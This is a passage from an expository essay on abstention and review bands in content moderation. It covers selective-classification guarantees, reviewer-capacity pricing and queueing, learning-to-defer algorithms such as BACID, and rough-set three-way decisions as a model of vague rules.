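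Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a weaker guarantee that tolerates noisy labels. Their method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score for each prediction and a fresh set of labelled items. The designer chooses a target error rate, such as 1%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as one in a thousand. The algorithm searches for the lowest confidence threshold that meets the target. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted items and uses that count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper limit is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more items; otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step is another chance to be misled by luck, so the algorithm divides the acceptable chance of failure among the steps.

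Even if a system accepts a thousand items without an error, the result could be partly luck, so a single test can show only that the true error rate is below about 0.7% at this level of certainty.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a neural network that was right about 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them. The last two columns here convert their results into counts per 10,000 images.

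| Target error rate | Images decided | Error rate among them | Abstentions per 10,000 | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 2,144 | 72 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1,534 | 126 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 1,034 | 234 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 682 | 354 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 404 | 466 |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 216 | 560 |

The test error stayed below the target every time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate while classifying almost 60% of the images. But an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

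The table also shows that choosing a target still involves a judgment about costs. Tightening the target from 6% to 5% takes 188 more abstentions and avoids 94 errors, or two abstentions per error avoided. Tightening it from 2% to 1% takes 610 more abstentions and avoids 54 errors, or about eleven per error avoided. A designer who insists on 1% is implicitly assuming that a review costs no more than about an eleventh as much as an error.

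A target error rate also treats all errors alike. If a platform decides 1,000 posts with a 1% error rate, the ten errors cost $200 if they are all misses and $20 if they are all false alarms. An overall limit on abstention has a similar weakness. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, tested a method of this kind on data about abalone, a shellfish, in which only 8% of the examples belonged to the class of interest. With an overall abstention limit of 30%, the system abstained on 73% of that rare class and recognised only 26% of the rare examples it did decide. Their own method sets a separate limit for each class. With both limits at 30%, it abstained on 28% of the rare examples and recognised 83% of those it decided. That is a large gain if only the automatic decisions count. But if a perfect reviewer handles the abstentions,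 the platform may want most of the rare and dangerous cases sent to review, so the choice of separate limits still depends on what reviews are for.

### Comparing curves

Researchers often summarize a risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes this as a standard way to compare models. A lower area is better, but an accurate classifier can have a low area even if its confidence scores are useless for choosing when to abstain.

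To separate the two, researchers compare each curve with an ideal one. A classifier that is right on 87% of items, as the single-threshold system was on the 100 comments, could in principle accept all its correct answers first and make no errors until coverage reached 87%. At 80% coverage, an ideal ordering would therefore have produced no errors, while the actual one produced errors on 6.25% of the accepted comments. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this difference the selective classification gap. Adding it up over all levels of coverage gives the excess area. A newer measure weights each point by its coverage so that a few very confident predictions don't dominate. This in effect counts errors as a share of all items, as Chow did.

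The gap depends on how the confidence scores rank the items. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet. One was the network's highest output for any class. The other measured how much the answer varied when the network was run repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

Rabanser and Papernot found that ordinary recalibration does little to narrow the gap, because it usually changes the scores but not their order. If a correction turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.6, the same item still comes first. Reordering the items requires information that isn't in the score, such as other features of the item or the predictions of several models.

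Calibration still matters when the review threshold is a probability. A designer who wants to review everything above 0.025 needs a score of 0.025 to correspond to a real 2.5% chance that the item is harmful. Ranking items by confidence is enough if the designer wants to decide a fixed share of them, such as the most confident 80%.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow proved that the rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, but in practice they are always estimates. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) used an example with two overlapping classes to show how errors in these estimates affect the rule. Their hypothetical classifier is accurate where the classes are well separated and inaccurate where they overlap, which is where abstention matters. In the overlap it overestimates the probability of one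 class and underestimates that of the other, so it accepts some items it should reject and rejects some it should accept. Raising the threshold fixes the first mistake and worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite, so no single threshold produces the right band.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class, higher for the class the system tends to overestimate and lower for the other. They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. Equal thresholds would already match Chow's rule, so the useful part is that different ones can be more accurate.

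Fumera and colleagues tested this on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to distinguish sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the rejection rates they compared, which went up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will fit the quirks of a particular test set better than one, so some of the improvement would probably disappear on new images.

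A platform with separate thresholds for allowing and blocking can make the same kind of correction. Suppose its classifier gives a score of 0.8 to posts of which only 60% are harmful. At the prices above, the platform would block these posts at an expected cost of $0.80 each, when reviewing them would cost $0.50 each. A higher blocking threshold would send them to review instead. But suppose that 0.8 is accurate for threats and too high for slang. A higher threshold would then correctly send the slang to review, but it would also send threats that the platform should block. No threshold can separate posts with the same score, so the platform needs a classifier that scores threats and slang differently.

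The low end of the band is more sensitive to small errors. A classifier that gives 0.01 to posts with a true probability of 0.05 is off by only four percentage points, but the platform will allow those posts at an expected cost of $1 each instead of reviewing them for $0.50 each. Language models whose scores bunch near 0 and 1 are likely to make this kind of mistake.

An alternative is to avoid estimating probabilities at all. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold an item's probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Learning which side an item is on is easier than learning its exact probability.

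They therefore train classifiers to answer that question directly. For the prices above, an engineer would train one classifier to treat a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm, so that it flags any post with more than a 2.5% chance of being harmful. A second classifier would treat a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss, so that it flags only posts with more than a 75% chance. The platform blocks a post if both classifiers flag it, allows it if neither does, and sends it to review if only the first does. With perfect classifiers, this produces the same decisions as the cost calculation. The drawback is that the prices are built into the training. If the review contract becomes more expensive, the platform has to retrain its classifiers, whereas with calibrated scores it could just move a threshold.

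### Why the source of the doubt drops out

The formula for the band contains only p and three prices, so it gives the same result for the same p, wherever p came from. The emoji insult, the firework question and the comment "bot" each had a score of 0.5. At the prices above, allowing any of them has an expected cost of $10, blocking it $1 and reviewing it $0.50, so all three go to a reviewer.

Supporters of the cost view can fairly count it as a strength that one calculation covers cheques, photographs and insults, and that an operator can use it to decide what to do today without a theory of vagueness. The calculation also explains facts that a theory of vagueness would struggle to explain. Two platforms with the same rule, classifier and posts can have very different bands because they pay their reviewers differently, so if "borderline" means only "in the review band", whether a comment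 is borderline depends partly on wages. A post with a 5% chance of being harmful can also be in the band while one with an 80% chance is outside it.

A vague case can also fall outside the review band. If Facebook's reviewers nearly always leave "bot" up, a classifier trained on their decisions may give it a score of 0.02, and the platform will allow it automatically even though the word is still vague.

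Defining p is a harder problem. Chow's printed characters always had a right answer, because somebody had set out to print a four or a nine, and a clerk with the cheque could usually tell which. The probability of error therefore had a clear meaning. If the rule really doesn't settle whether "bot" is a character claim, it is unclear what "the probability that the comment breaks the rule" means. The platform can repair the calculation by defining p as something definite, such as the probability that a reviewer would remove the comment. But the reviewer is then "always right" only by definition, and the $0.50 pays for a ruling, whereas Chow's clerk supplied a correction.

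The statistics of selective classification don't separate these cases either. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real classifier and the ideal one into several sources, one of which is noise that would remain even for the best possible classifier. The firework question and "bot" would both count as this kind of noise. They suggest handling it by collecting additional or repeated labels. That would average out a tired reviewer's mistakes, but for "bot" it might only give a more precise estimate of how reviewers split.

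A small change to the costs restores part of the distinction. Soen considers a version in which abstaining hands the item to the best possible predictor, and the cost of abstaining includes any uncertainty that predictor still has. The system should then abstain when its probabilities are far from the true ones, whether or not they are near the middle. The emoji insult would still go to review, because its true probability is close to 1 and the classifier gave it 0.5. The firework question would not, because 0.5 is already the correct probability for those words. This version can't be used as it stands because it requires the true probabilities, which the classifier is there to estimate.

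## The review band as a queue: sizing it to the reviewers available

The cost calculation sets no limit on the number of reviews. With a perfect reviewer at $0.50 a post, every post with a 2.5% to 75% chance of being harmful goes to review, whether that means a thousand posts or a billion. People who run review teams have to start from the number of reviewers they have that week, and the band can be only as wide as those reviewers can handle.

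Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when the site had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Suppose each reviewer makes 300 decisions a day, though a single decision can take anything from a few seconds to many minutes. Together they could then review 4.5 million of the 2 billion posts published each day, or about 0.2%. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that share to about 0.45%.

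If just 1% of posts scored between 0.025 and 0.75, the band would hold 20 million posts a day, more than four times what the reviewers could handle. Over three quarters of the posts worth reviewing would go unreviewed.

### The price of a review slot

One way to choose which posts to review is to rank them by how much a review would save and work down the list until the reviewers run out of time. Suppose again that a miss costs $20, a false alarm costs $2, and reviewers are always right. Here 9,000 posts arrive, and the reviewers have time for 2,000. Without a review, the platform allows or blocks a post, whichever has the lower expected cost. A perfect review removes that cost, so it saves the same amount, before the review fee.

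| Chance of harm | Posts | Best automatic decision | Saved by a review | Posts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Block | $1.80 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 600 | Block | $1.40 | 600 |
| 6% | 2,000 | Allow | $1.20 | 400 |
| 60% | 400 | Block | $0.80 | 0 |
| 3% | 5,000 | Allow | $0.60 | 0 |

Every review in the table would save more than the $0.50 fee. But the last slot goes to a post with a 6% chance of harm, where review saves $1.20. Reviewing any other post in that slot would have to save at least as much, so the price of a slot is $1.20. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call the amount above the fee, here $0.70, the "shadow price of capacity".

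This price replaces the review cost in both thresholds. The lower one becomes 1.20/20, or 0.06, and the upper one 1 − 1.20/2, or 0.40. With 3,700 slots, the price would fall to $0.80 and the band would run from 0.04 to 0.60. With 9,000 or more, only the $0.50 fee would remain, and the band would return to 0.025 to 0.75. The company pays salaried reviewers whether or not they review a particular post, but when they are busy, a slot still costs $1.20 because another post could have used it.

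The number of reviewers is fixed only in the short run. A company that can provide a review slot for $0.50 and save $1.20 with it should keep hiring until an extra slot saves only $0.50. At that point, the queue and the cost calculation give the same band. If a shortage lasts for years, the company may be unable to find enough people who read a certain language, or it may not believe that a miss costs $20.

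The price of $1.20 a slot applies to posts with very different stakes. If a viral video's large audience makes each error a hundred times as costly as in the table, its band runs from 0.0006 to 0.994, so almost any doubt justifies a review. If errors on a mild insult cost a twentieth as much as in the table, a review can save at most 9 cents, so the insult never gets one. When reviewers can see only one post in 440, reach and severity will often matter more than how doubtful the post is, which fits the way Meta ranks its queue.

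### Reviewers who make mistakes

*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and software, gives a more general form of the loss calculation. The total loss includes the machine's errors on the items it decides and people's errors on the items the machine passes to them.

Suppose that reviewers let through 10% of the harmful posts they see and remove 10% of the harmless ones. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, a review now has three costs:

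- the fee, $0.50
- the reviewer's possible miss, p × 10% × $20, or 2p
- the reviewer's possible false alarm, (1 − p) × 10% × $2, or 0.20 − 0.20p

These add up to 0.70 + 1.80p. Allowing the post still costs 20p, so it costs the same as reviewing when 18.2p = 0.70, or p ≈ 0.038. Blocking still costs 2 − 2p, so it costs the same as reviewing when 3.8p = 1.30, or p ≈ 0.34. The band shrinks from 0.025–0.75 to about 0.038–0.34.

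Most of the change is at the upper end. At a 50% chance of harm, blocking costs $1.00. A perfect review would cost $0.50, but a review with these error rates costs $1.60, because one in twenty restores a harmful post at a cost of $20. The band would run from 0.035 to 0.72 if reviewers made only false alarms, and from 0.028 to 0.375 if they made only misses. The main danger is therefore a reviewer who releases something the software would have blocked. If both error rates rise above about 36%, the band disappears, and the platform does better without reviewers even at $0.50 a post.

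Reviewer mistakes also change which posts should get the limited review slots. With these reviewers, reviewing a post with a 30% chance of harm saves $0.66 before the fee, down from $1.40, and reviewing one with a 6% chance saves $0.89, down from $1.20. The platform should therefore block the 30% posts automatically and give their 600 slots to 6% posts. The price of a slot is now $0.89, and the band runs from 0.06 to 0.24.

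Reviewers' error rates can also depend on the size of the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as a function of the work a person has already done. Its system decides whether to defer based on both the new item and that cumulative workload, which it must keep between a lower and an upper limit. If a long shift raised both error rates from 10% to 20%, the band in the example would shrink again, to about 0.055–0.20. A platform that widens its band without hiring more reviewers may therefore make each review less valuable.

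All of this assumes that a post has a right answer for the reviewer to miss, which "bot" may not have.

### Why reviewers need spare time

In the table, the reviewers used all 2,000 slots. A real team that planned to use every minute would build up a backlog. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Facebook used to simulate changes to its review queues before making them. In one simulation, a team in Texas took over an additional queue, which raised its workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours out of 1,660 available. The average time from a post's arrival in the queue to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

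A 3% increase in work made posts wait seven times as long because it cut reviewers' spare time from 59 hours to 7. Posts arrive unevenly, and reviewers need that time to catch up after a burst.

The penalty for sending a case to review should rise with the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of human experts. If c is the penalty for keeping one question waiting for one period, and μ is the chance that the experts finish a question in that period, then the total penalty for clearing a queue of b questions is c × b(b + 1)/(2μ) on average. Adding one question to the queue raises this by c(b + 1)/μ.

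Suppose each waiting post costs a platform one cent a minute (c = $0.01), because some posts go on doing harm and others are wrongly hidden, and the reviewers finish a post every two minutes on average (μ = 0.5). With the $0.50 fee and perfect reviewers, the band changes as follows.

| Posts already waiting | Cost of the wait | Total price of a review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.02 | $0.52 | 0.026–0.74 |
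| 9 | $0.20 | $0.70 | 0.035–0.65 |
| 24 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 0.05–0.50 |
| 49 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 0.075–0.25 |
| 65 | $1.32 | $1.82 | None |

The platform would send a post with a 60% chance of harm to a reviewer on a quiet morning but block it without review on a busy afternoon.

The table understates the delay caused by escalating a post, because it leaves out posts that arrive later and wait behind it. To include them, Saketos and colleagues work backwards from the last period, comparing the expected future costs with and without one more question in the queue. Their system defers a question to an expert when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the expert's fee plus this difference. They tested the method on medical exam questions with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but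 with slower experts, a version that ignored the queue did much worse.

Wang and Rachev reach a similar rule and also consider what happens if the platform limits the risk it will accept from automatic decisions. Some posts then have to go to a reviewer however long the queue is. If Facebook's limit required reviews for 0.3% of posts, reviewers would receive 6 million posts a day but could decide only 4.5 million, so the backlog would grow by 1.5 million a day. No choice of thresholds within that limit could fix this, so the company would have to hire more reviewers, reduce the number of posts, or accept more risk.

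Wang and Rachev also consider a classifier that suddenly becomes less reliable, perhaps because users have adopted new slang. Each automatic decision is then riskier, which favors sending more posts to review. But if the problem lasts, these posts will fill the queue and make each review slot more valuable, so the system has reason to be more selective. Their proof that it should send more posts to review assumes that the first effect is at least as large as the second. They consider this typical of areas such as fraud and healthcare, where a miss does far more harm than a delay. The assumption may not hold for a moderation team that is already overloaded.

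### Two systems at Facebook

The QUEST simulator replays past posts with their scores, views and final decisions. An engineer can change a threshold in the replay and see how many extra posts would enter the queue and how many violations the reviewers would catch. The engineer can then pick a threshold by its effect on the team's workload.

The simulator also tests ways of ordering the work. In one test, each post's priority was its estimated chance of needing escalation plus a bonus that grew the longer it waited. With a larger bonus, fewer posts missed their review deadline, but the posts that needed escalation waited longer. Another test compared a strict ranking of three groups of queues with a percentage split between them. When reviewers were scarce, the strict ranking prevented more harm for the time spent. With more reviewers, the split did better because reviewers could also reach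 valuable work in the lower-ranked group. The published charts hide Facebook's real values, so they show only the direction of these effects.

In both the simulator and the real system, reviewers can take only the posts they have the skills for, such as knowing the language. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model a separate long-run limit and learns who is good at what as the work comes in. A single overall budget would miss these limits, because English-speaking reviewers with spare time can't help with a backlog in Burmese. The price of a review slot therefore differs by language. If a slot costs $0.70 in English and $1.50 in Burmese, the platform sends an English comment with a 50% chance of harm to a reviewer but blocks the same comment in Burmese without a review.

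The second system, by Vashist Avadhanula and colleagues at Meta (2022), is designed for a platform with many classifiers that score on different scales, according to Lykouris and Weng. It divides each classifier's scores into ranges and learns from reviewers' decisions how to rescale each range. It then takes the highest rescaled score as its estimate of the post's severity. The system raises the estimate for ranges with few decisions so that reviewers see more posts from those ranges and the estimate improves.

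Whenever a reviewer becomes free, one version of this system picks the available post where a review would prevent the most harm per unit of time, based on predicted views and severity. It has no fixed threshold for review, so the review band is the set of posts that reviewers reach in time.

### Weighing a missed review against a longer queue

Lykouris and Weng regard both Facebook systems as essentially fixed two-threshold policies. That seems a little unfair to the version that picks from a pool, which automatically sends fewer posts to review when there are fewer reviewers. But their two objections to fixed thresholds hold more generally. Such thresholds ignore the length of the queue, and they use only the average harm of similar posts and ignore how much those posts differ.

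Their model sorts posts into types, with posts of the same type looking identical to the software. Each post also has a cost, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is healthy, which only a reviewer can see. With enough data, the software can learn the average cost of a type and how widely the costs vary, but not which posts of that type are harmful.

Suppose half of a group of mild insults each do 0.1 units of harm a day, and the other half are each worth 0.1 units a day as conversation. Their average value is zero, so this type looks as borderline as possible. Yet leaving them all up loses only 0.05 units per post per day compared with getting every decision right. Now suppose that in a group of war videos, nine in ten are each worth 1 unit a day as news, and one in ten does 4 units of harm a day as incitement. Their average is 0.5 units of benefit, so the platform should leave unreviewed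 videos up. But this loses 0.4 units per video per day, eight times as much as for the insults. Reviewers should therefore see the videos first, although their average is much further from zero.

Reviewers should get the posts whose averages are closest to the middle if costs are normally distributed with the same spread for every type. Otherwise, this rule can waste their time on posts where they have little to correct. For example, a reviewer who reads one more of many near-identical "bot" comments might add hardly anything to what the software had already detected.

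Each post in the model has a lifetime, the number of periods in which people view it. If an unreviewed post loses r units per period over a lifetime of ℓ periods, the total loss is r × ℓ. If a reviewer reaches it after d periods, the loss is at most r × d. Admitting more posts to the queue reduces the first kind of loss, but the longer queue increases the second. The algorithm that balances them, called BACID, has three steps:

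1. When a post arrives, leave it up if the average cost of its type is zero or less, and otherwise take it down. This decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
2. Multiply r × ℓ by a constant, β. Add the post to the queue if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
3. For each type, multiply the number of waiting posts by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. Give the reviewers the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

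The second step can use the number of waiting posts to measure delay because, by Little's law, the total time that posts spend waiting equals the queue length summed over all periods.

A larger β admits more posts. Leaving out constants, the loss from unreviewed posts exceeds an ideal benchmark by at most 1/β per period, and the loss from waiting is at most K × β × ℓ, where K is the number of types. Setting β to 1/√(Kℓ) makes both equal to √(Kℓ). (The benchmark has the same review capacity, but its reviews take no time.)

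Lykouris and Weng compare this with two extremes, in an example where one post arrives per period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the platform reviews nothing, its average loss exceeds the benchmark by at least rℓ/2. If it sends everything to review, the queue grows until reviewers reach posts only after their lifetimes have ended, and the excess is at least rℓ/6. Making lifetimes a hundred times longer multiplies these minimum excesses by a hundred, but BACID's bound only by ten. Any deterministic policy based on queue length has a worst-case excess loss of at least √ℓ/6, so none can guarantee much better than BACID.

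A fixed threshold can do as badly as no review, because every post that arrives might be of a type it excludes from review. This worst case is a harsh test, since a real platform would notice its reviewers sitting idle and move the threshold.

The simulations give a better idea of ordinary conditions. In the main one, two types of post arrive over 500,000 periods, and the reviewers have time for about 63% of them. There are nine reviewers for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the pattern repeats. The average cost is −1 for the first type and 0.1 for the second, with the same spread. For a lifetime of 500 periods, BACID's rule admits a post of the first type if at most one other is waiting, and a post of the second type if at most five are.

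BACID's loss stayed close to the benchmark for every lifetime from 50 to 500 periods. The five alternatives did much worse, and their excess losses generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One alternative adjusted its admissions to the arrival rates and the number of reviewers on duty, but not to the queue. Its plan used all of the reviewers' time, which was also the Texas team's problem.

These results come from artificial data with two types, known lifetimes and reviewers who never make mistakes. A real classifier distinguishes so many types that a post might be the only one of its type in the queue, and BACID would then admit far too much. For that case, Lykouris and Weng have a version that counts all waiting posts with similar review times. They leave fallible reviewers as an open problem.

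### Learning only from reviewed posts

So far we have assumed that the software is given the average cost of each type. In practice it has to estimate these costs from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers see only the posts that the software sends them, a problem known as selective labels. If a platform allows everything below 0.025, it gets no decisions on those posts from the queue and may never discover that some of them are harmful.

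A common remedy in machine learning is optimism, which here means overestimating the benefit of a review until enough data shows otherwise. Avadhanula's system works this way. Lykouris and Weng show how it can fail in a simulation where half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, and the algorithm starts without either figure. Text posts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos only 1,000, so the algorithm lets a longer queue of text posts build up. It always picks from the longer queue, so it never sends the reviewers a video. Its estimate of the videos' average cost therefore stays at zero, and it leaves up all of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrive.

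Each choice looked reasonable on its own, because reviewing a text post saved more than reviewing one short-lived video. But the algorithm didn't account for how a decision about one video would improve the automatic decisions on all later ones. The corrected version, OLBACID, adds a second queue for posts whose type it can't yet confidently place above or below zero. Reviewers always take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, which limits their extra work. In the same simulation, OLBACID soon learned that the videos were harmful.

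Saketos and colleagues face the same problem with their language model. Their system runs each question through the model several times and uses the number of matching answers as a measure of confidence, but the model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. It therefore defers more questions at the beginning, though fewer when the queue is long, and the extra deferrals decline as the experts' answers come back. If the algorithm took early results at face value, a lucky run could make an unreliable level look reliable, and the system would stop sending those questions to the experts, whose answers would have revealed the error. If the right decision at each level is clear-cut, the total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

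Selective labels can also keep a classifier applying an earlier reading of a vague rule. Once the classifier has learned to score "bot" at 0.02, reviewers stop seeing such comments in the queue. If reviewers later read "negative character claim" more broadly, the queue would provide no new decisions on "bot" for retraining the classifier. User reports, appeals and random samples could still provide some, but a random sample of 2 billion posts a day would contain very few such comments.

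## The review band as the boundary of a vague concept

On the third view, a middle category can come from vagueness in the rule itself, whereas the cost calculation and the queue would produce a review band even if every rule were precise. For example, "negative character claim" clearly covers "cowardly" and clearly doesn't cover "wrong about the date", but it may or may not cover "bot", and neither cheaper reviews nor better software would settle whether it does.

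The best argument for this view starts from the different ways a reasonable person could make a vague word precise. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) use three possible cut-offs for "tall": 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall by all three, and a man of 170 cm by none. A man of 179 cm is tall by only one, so according to supervaluationism, "he is tall" is neither true nor false.

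Content rules can work in the same way. A moderator could reasonably take "negative character claim" to cover only words that name a moral or mental failing, to include words that imply one, or to include any demeaning label. "Cowardly" is a character claim on all three readings. "Bot", aimed at someone suspected of posting for money, is one only on the two broader readings. The posts on which reasonable readings disagree form a middle category that can be defined without a score, a price or a number of reviewers.

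The edges of this category are blurred too, because it is unclear exactly which readings are reasonable. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A review band from 0.3 to 0.7 has two exact edges, so it can at best approximate the boundary of a vague word.

### Rough sets

In 1982 the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak proposed a way to find a middle category in a table of data. The method groups items into blocks whose members are alike on every recorded feature. Let Y be the set of posts that break the rule, and let [x] be the block that contains post x. Pawlak defined three sets:

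- The lower approximation contains every x whose whole block lies inside Y. These posts definitely break the rule.
- The upper approximation contains every x whose block has at least one member in Y. These posts possibly break the rule.
- The boundary region contains the posts that are in the upper approximation but not the lower one.

*Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) gives an example with six patients and two recorded symptoms. Two of the patients have a high fever and a cough, but one has flu and the other a cold, so both fall in the boundary region for flu.

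The following table records two features of each post, the insult and whether its target reported it. Moderators' decisions stand in for the truth about which posts break the rule.

| Post | Insult | Target reported it | Moderators' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cowardly" | Yes | Remove |
| 2 | "cowardly" | Yes | Remove |
| 3 | "bot" | Yes | Remove |
| 4 | "bot" | Yes | Keep |
| 5 | "cowardly" | No | Keep |
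| 6 | "bot" | No | Keep |

Posts 1 and 2 form a block, and moderators removed both, so they make up the lower approximation. Posts 3 and 4 share a block, but moderators removed only one of them, so they are the boundary region. Posts 5 and 6 each have their own block, and moderators removed neither.

This boundary may have nothing to do with vagueness. Perhaps the "bot" in post 4 was an automated account and the "bot" in post 3 was a person. Adding a column for account type would then split the block and empty the boundary region. Fujita and Smarandache attribute the boundary in rough sets to the limits of what someone has observed.

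But suppose that both targets were people and that the two threads were alike in every way that matters under the rule. Then no relevant column would separate them, and either a moderator made a mistake or the rule permits both decisions. Rough sets therefore suggest a way to find real borderline cases by repeatedly adding relevant features, setting aside the mistakes, and seeing which blocks remain mixed.

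The difficulty is deciding which features are relevant. If the table recorded the exact time of each post, nearly every post would have its own block and the boundary would vanish, whatever the rule was. People can also disagree about which features count. In the Navalny case, the Oversight Board thought that moderators should consider the political setting, but Facebook's rule left it out.

### Yao's three-way decisions

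Pawlak's definition is strict. If moderators removed 999 posts in a block and kept one, all 1,000 fall in the boundary region. Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, relaxed it by putting two thresholds on p, the share of the block that breaks the rule. Above the upper threshold the system accepts that a post belongs to the set of violations, below the lower one it rejects this, and in between it defers. ("Reject" here means leaving the post up, whereas Chow used the word for declining to decide.)

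Lang and Cai (2015) explain in *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* how Yao's thresholds follow from six losses, one for each combination of an action and a true state. The dollar values are the prices from the earlier cost calculation.

| Action | Post breaks the rule | Post keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accept (remove the post) | A₁ = $0 | A₀ = $2 |
| Defer (send it to review) | D₁ = $0.50 | D₀ = $0.50 |
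| Reject (leave it up) | R₁ = $20 | R₀ = $0 |

The expected loss is pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀ for accepting, pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀ for deferring and pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀ for rejecting. Accepting is at least as good as deferring when

p(D₁ − A₁) ≥ (1 − p)(A₀ − D₀).

Solving for p gives the upper threshold:

α = (A₀ − D₀) / [(A₀ − D₀) + (D₁ − A₁)]

Rejecting is at least as good as deferring when p(R₁ − D₁) ≤ (1 − p)(D₀ − R₀), which gives the lower threshold:

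β = (D₀ − R₀) / [(D₀ − R₀) + (R₁ − D₁)]

With the values in the table, α is 1.50/2.00, or 0.75, and β is 0.50/20, or 0.025, as before. If both errors have a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of t, the thresholds are 1 − t and t, which is Chow's rule. The extra losses let the formulas account for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer gets 10% of each kind of post wrong, D₁ rises to $2.50 and D₀ to $0.70, and the band is about 0.038 to 0.34, as in the earlier calculation.

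If reviews are free, so that D₁ and D₀ are both zero, then α is 1 and β is 0, and every block with any mixture goes to review. Boffa and Ciucci (2023) point out in *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions* that these thresholds restore Pawlak's original regions. Pawlak's boundary is therefore the review band that a cost-minimising platform would choose in this case.

Boffa and Ciucci also show that p doesn't have to be a probability. In their example, planners in Buenos Aires must decide which areas need more morning buses. They convert the share of students in each area who take the bus into a degree to which that share is "extremely big". Areas with a degree of at least 0.6 get more buses, those at 0.3 or below don't, and the rest wait. By the paper's formula, a share of 93% has a degree of about 0.28, 95% about 0.59 and 96% about 0.75. The planners postpone a decision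 on the 95% area even if they have counted every student, because 95% only partly fits the phrase "extremely big".

The same formula therefore has two readings, and the thresholds don't show which is true. A post in the middle may have a 50% chance of breaking the rule, or it may half fit the rule's wording.

### Four marks of a vague boundary

A review band that tracks vagueness should have four marks:

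- It survives a perfect classifier, meaning one that knows every relevant fact and makes no mistake that a competent judge could correct.
- It stays put when the price of a review changes.
- It shrinks when somebody makes the rule more precise.
- It holds cases on which fully informed judges may differ, without either having missed a fact or misunderstood the rule.

The review band from the cost calculation would mostly disappear if the classifier were perfect. A perfect classifier would settle the emoji insult and, given the user's reason for asking, the firework question. "Bot" could still get a middle score, but only if the platform defines the score by what informed reviewers would decide.

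A cost-based review band does not match the boundary of a vague concept, because it narrows as reviews become more expensive. Lang and Cai give the example of a cook who has cracked five eggs into a bowl and suspects that the sixth is bad. Cracking it into the same bowl could ruin the five eggs, while using a second bowl means extra washing-up. If an egg costs 1 unit and the washing-up half a unit, the second bowl is worth using when the chance of a bad egg exceeds 10%. If the price of an egg rises to 1.2 units, that threshold falls to about 8%, though the egg is no more likely to be bad. This dependence on price is deliberate. Yao's page *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as a tolerance for errors, computed from the costs of the decisions.

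Replacing the probability with a degree of fit doesn't remove the problem. In *Decision-theoretic rough sets-based three-way approximations of interval-valued fuzzy sets*, Lang (2014) restates a formula for rounding such degrees to 0, one half or 1. If all rounding errors have equal weight, degrees between 0.25 and 0.75 become one half. If errors from rounding to 0 or 1 have three times the weight, that range widens to 0.125–0.875. More items then count as doubtful, even though each fits the word as well as before.

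A more precise rule tends to shrink the cost-based band, but not always. If Facebook listed "bot" as a character claim, reviewers would agree more often, and a classifier retrained on their decisions would give the word a higher score. Without retraining, the score would stay the same. Some precise rules are also hard to apply. Replacing a ban on insulting "children" with a ban on insulting anyone under 18 would make clear which teenagers are covered, but a classifier without access to dates of birth would be just as uncertain about them.

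The cost-based band is also a poor guide to where informed judges may differ. It includes many posts that are almost certainly harmless and can leave out "bot".

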